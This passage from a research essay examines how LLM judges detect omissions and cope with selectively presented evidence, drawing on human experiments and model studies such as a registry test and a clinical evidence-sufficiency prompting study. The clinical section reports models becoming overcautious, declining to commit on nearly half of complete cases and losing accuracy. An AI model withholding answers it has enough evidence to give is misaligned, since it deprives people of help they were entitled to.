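| Searched prompt, score below 8 | 32.2% | 5.2% | 76% |
| Best baseline judge, original rule | 29.9% | 9.8% | 60% |
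| Full pipeline, any critical fact absent | 51.7% | 22.4% | 54% |

At the new threshold, the searched prompt caught slightly more incomplete notes than the best baseline judge and raised about half as many false alarms. No threshold for the baseline judge matched that detection rate while keeping false alarms near 5%. Reasoning therefore seems useful for catching naturally occurring omissions, but most of the apparent gain at the original threshold came from flagging far more notes.

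The comparison favours the searched prompt somewhat, because Fox and colleagues used the same notes to choose its new threshold and to measure its performance. The result also comes from a single run. The 87 notes contain many errors besides omissions, and the searched prompt tells the judge to look for false statements too. Its flags are only scores, which don't identify the error, so some of the 74 notes may have been flagged for a false statement while the judge missed the omission.

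The false-alarm rates are upper limits, as they were for the pipeline. At the original threshold, they ranged from 30% to 71% across the three commercial products. One product may write shorter notes than another, and a threshold that suits one could be useless for the other.

A developer who wants to use a reasoning judge this way should therefore set the threshold separately for each product:

1. Collect notes from the product that clinicians have compared with the transcripts and accepted as complete.
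2. Run the judge on them with the prompt, model and reasoning setting it will have in use.
3. Choose the highest threshold that keeps false alarms at an acceptable rate.
4. Measure the false-alarm rate again on accepted notes that played no part in choosing the threshold, and measure detection on notes with known omissions.

The fourth step needs a fairly large sample. For a false-alarm rate *f* measured on *n* complete notes, the 95% margin of error is roughly

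1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*) / *n*).

If the true rate is 5%, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points with 47 notes and three with 200. The developer would also have to repeat the measurement after changing the model or its reasoning setting, since either can change how often a complete note scores 10.

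## Judging selected evidence when the full record is unavailable

Every method that helped judges find omissions on OmissionBench relied on the transcript. A judge reading a seller's brochure, one side's legal brief or only the favourable results has no comparable record to check against.

### What the judge needs to know

To correct for the selection, a judge has to work out how many items existed, who chose which ones to show and by what rule, and what the unseen items probably say. If there were *n* items and the judge sees *k* of them, its best estimate of the average over all *n* is

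(sum of the *k* visible items + (*n* − *k*) × expected value of an unseen item) / *n*.

The selection rule matters as much as the number. Take the company from the opening section, which ran ten tests and printed four passes, and assume again that every pass rate was equally likely beforehand. Three different rules could have produced the same brochure:

| How the company chose the four results | Expected passes among the six unseen tests | Expected pass rate over all ten |
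|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 90% |
| Passes first, until the four spaces were full | 3 | 70% |
| Every pass and no failures | 0 | 40% |

A prompt therefore has to supply the total and the rule, or at least evidence about them, along with some idea of how such products usually perform. For the brochure it might read:

> The manufacturer ran ten tests. Its brochure had room for four results, and it printed passes first. State how many results are missing and how many of those were probably passes. Then estimate the pass rate over all ten tests. If you don't know the total number of tests or the rule for choosing which results to print, answer CANNOT TELL and name what you lack.

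### Why "be sceptical" isn't enough

Suppose company A ran four tests and passed them all, while company B ran ten, passed four and printed only those. Their brochures could be identical. A judge that receives only the brochures is then as likely to give any particular score to A as to B under a given prompt, so paired discrimination is exactly 0.5. An instruction to be sceptical can lower both scores, but it can't help the judge rank A above B, and neither can a critique or a larger reasoning budget.

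Lower scores may still be more accurate on average if most sellers hide failures, but a judge that marks every brochure down will underrate honest companies.

Real brochures can also contain clues to what was left out. Tests numbered 2, 5, 7 and 9 suggest that there were others, and a judge with general knowledge of the product might notice that the brochure doesn't mention a fire test. A sceptical prompt, or one that asks the judge to consider the opposite, could lead it to use such clues. If the brochure contains no clues, only more information helps.

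### Drawing attention to unseen evidence

People often fail to correct for selection even when they have all the facts. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had a computer draw six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants for accurate estimates of their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed more numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. After a guess of "above", it revealed every remaining number over 100, and added lower ones only if there were fewer than three of those.

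In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two unseen numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the correct estimate was (520 + 2 × 70) / 6 = 110. Their median answer was 120. A control group, which also saw a 70 in place of each unseen number, gave a median answer of 110.

Participants could start only after correctly answering questions about how the computer chose the numbers. When Enke later asked for the average of numbers above or below 100, almost 80% got it right. Most of them therefore knew enough to correct for the selection.

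Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers, so an answer of 120 in that task scores 0.5. Four changes to the experiment tested possible remedies:

| Change | Effect on neglect |
|---|---|
| A hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer didn't reveal | Mean fell from 0.50 to 0.30, median from 0.50 to 0.10 |
| Simpler numbers, all 70 or 130 | 0.25 to 0.29 lower |
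| Two draws instead of six | 0.17 to 0.29 lower |
| Feedback during six earlier tasks, including the true answer | No reduction |

The comparisons for simpler numbers and fewer draws used a harder set of numbers as the baseline. In both, an unseen number had to be 70, so working it out was equally easy with and without the change. Only the rest of the arithmetic got easier. Enke concludes that many people don't think of the unseen numbers at all, especially when they are busy calculating. Another version of the experiment supports this. The computer picked the visible numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and many participants still averaged only the numbers they saw.

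The hint reminded participants to use the total and the rule, which they already knew. A model judge reading a brochure usually knows neither, so the same hint would only lead it to think about an unknown number of tests. If the prompt does supply both facts, adding the hint seems sensible. A developer could also ask the judge for the total, the rule and the expected unseen result, then have a program do the arithmetic. Nobody seems to have tried either approach on a model judge.

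### Evidence from one side of a dispute

Telling the judge that its evidence comes from an interested party may not be enough to prevent bias. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) found that people remained biased after a clear disclosure of this kind. Students read about six legal cases and estimated how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, had sided with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, and the instructions repeatedly told them so. The arguments added no facts to the background summary that everyone received.

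Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments estimated 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's estimated 9.5. Students who read both sides estimated 11.3. The one-sided readers were also more confident, though no more accurate. Their 90% ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide, against 11.1 for students who had read both sides. In a later experiment with videotaped arguments, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to nearly five votes.

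Brenner and colleagues then tried a very small intervention on 149 students who had read only one side. Before estimating the vote, half of them rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This cut the gap between plaintiff-side and defendant-side readers' estimates from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The average rating was 2.8 on a scale where 3 meant equally strong. So the students could recognise that the unseen side probably had a good case, but they didn't allow for it unless asked.

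In one of the cases, the question lowered the plaintiff-side readers' average estimate from 15.7 to 13.9 and raised the defendant-side readers' from 5.9 to 10.1. A prompt that only made judges stricter with every text would have moved both averages in the same direction, so the question did more than make the students cautious. The estimates moved closer together, but no group read both sides, so the experiment doesn't show whether they became more accurate.

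The exercise also depended on the background summary, which students could use to guess what the other side would argue. A model judging a legal brief could make similar guesses if the prompt included a neutral statement of the facts. It would have much less information to use when judging a brochure.

### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

Another option is to have a model decide whether it has enough evidence before it answers. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested this on models answering clinical questions rather than on judges. Many of the questions lacked details a doctor would want. The prompt told the model to list what evidence was present and what was missing, decide whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus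 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each answered 300 items with this prompt and with a plain one.

A model judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled an answer unsafe if it was too definite for the evidence. The share it labelled unsafe fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers, the share fell by only 13.1 points. Across a larger set of 3,534 answers, the two judges disagreed on 1,162, and GPT-5.4-nano was stricter in all but 15 of those cases. Two physicians reviewed 46 answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and agreed with Sonnet on all of them. Both judges found an improvement, but a developer who used only one could have misjudged its size by about a factor of two.

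The prompt also made models less willing to commit to an answer when they had enough information. On cases with complete information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and models declined to commit in 46.4% of answers, up from 12.7%. Accuracy fell by 2 points for GPT-5.5 and 58 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A third model scored these diagnoses, and no clinician checked its scores.

Models that listed the missing evidence seldom identified the right gap. The share of answers that asked for more information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%, but the share that identified what Afrasyab had removed rose only from 8.3% to 19.4%. More than a third of the items were complete, reworded or naturally vague, with nothing deliberately removed. Even if every success came from the other items, the success rate on those would be about 31%.

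Afrasyab also separated the effect of the list from that of the instruction to hold back, using a smaller set of items. The headings alone lowered the unsafe share by 9.0 points, and adding the instruction lowered it by another 14.8. When the same headings came with an instruction to commit to an answer, the unsafe share was 79.8%, compared with 46.7% for the plain prompt. A model can evidently list missing evidence and still ignore it. Afrasyab's company funded the study.

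A developer could still let a model that judges brochures answer CANNOT TELL, but should first check how often it gives that answer when the brochure and prompt contain everything it needs to decide.

### Warning a judge that its record has gaps

The closest test on model judges, in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave them a registry with entries missing. It used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. Each judge saw a question, an answer that cited the old standard, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, without the sentences that stated the replacement. The judge also saw a line from a registry of replacements. The experimenters had deleted half the registry's entries, so for 24 of the old standards the line wrongly read "in force".

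The table shows how many of those 24 faulty answers each judge caught under different versions of the registry line.

| Judge | No registry | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | Warning that the registry is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
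| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did better with no registry than with one missing a random half of its entries. The true statement "No replacement recorded" suppressed nearly as many catches as the false statement did. A brochure that leaves out failures can mislead in the same way. A warning or an "unverified" label restored most of the catches for three judges. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and each judge ran only once per prompt. The drop in catches recurred when the experimenters deleted a different random half of the entries.

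The warning also brought back false alarms. The judges saw 48 correct answers citing standards that newer ones had updated but not replaced. When the damaged registry was presented as authoritative, Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of these. With the warning, Gemini flagged 6 and GPT-5.5 flagged 8, the same as with no registry. The warning seems to have made the judges rely on the documents again, without helping them tell which registry entries to distrust.

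This result is encouraging for a judge that has other evidence to fall back on, but it gives no reason to expect a similar warning to help a judge that has only a brochure.

The experimenters also let the judges report that the registry conflicted with the documents. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faulty answers, and the other judges did so for zero to three. Adding an answer option is easy, but a judge may not use it.

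### A list fixed in advance

Where the judge can't infer what is missing, the developer can change what the seller has to submit. The idea is to settle what a complete report must contain before anyone sees the results:

1. Obtain a list of required items from a test plan, a contract or a regulation. Researchers who register a clinical trial, for example, name the outcomes they will measure before it starts.
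2. Store a dated copy, so that nobody can quietly drop an item later.
3. Have the judge run a closed check on each item and mark it as reported with a favourable result, reported with an unfavourable one, or absent.
4. Let a program apply a rule chosen beforehand, such as returning any submission with a required item absent.

If the list names ten tests and the brochure reports four passes, the judge marks six results absent without guessing at the company's motives. If the buyer counts absent results as failures, the company gains no advantage by hiding a failure.

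The registry experiment gives some support for checking against a list. When the registry was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faulty answers, and a simple lookup program would have caught them all. A program can match items that have fixed names or numbers, so the judge is needed only when the wording varies.

The same experiment shows that a judge given a list may stop looking for problems the list doesn't cover, even when the evidence is in front of it. One safeguard is to run the judge again without the list and flag anything that either run flags. The published counts suggest that this would have helped Gemma, which hardly responded to the warning. Combining its run with the warning and its run without the list would have caught at least 37 of the 48 faulty answers instead of 29, but would also have wrongly flagged 6 or 7 of the 48 answers about updated standards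 instead of 1.

The seller can also get around a list by repeating a test until the product passes and reporting only the last attempt, so the list should require the number of attempts as well as the result. Legal arguments are harder to cover with a list, because nobody can list everything the other side might argue. A list of the points the law requires the plaintiff to prove would at least show which ones a brief skips.

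### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have given model judges only selected evidence and varied the prompt or the reasoning budget. We therefore don't know whether telling models the total and the selection rule makes them correct their estimates, or whether the interventions that helped people also help models. The fixed-list procedure is also untested on selected evidence.

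Enke's task would be a good starting point because its correct answer can be computed. An experimenter could present the numbers as test results in a brochure and compare a plain prompt, a sceptical one, one that supplies the total and the rule, and one that adds the hint. Some brochures should report every result, to check whether a prompt only makes the judge stricter.
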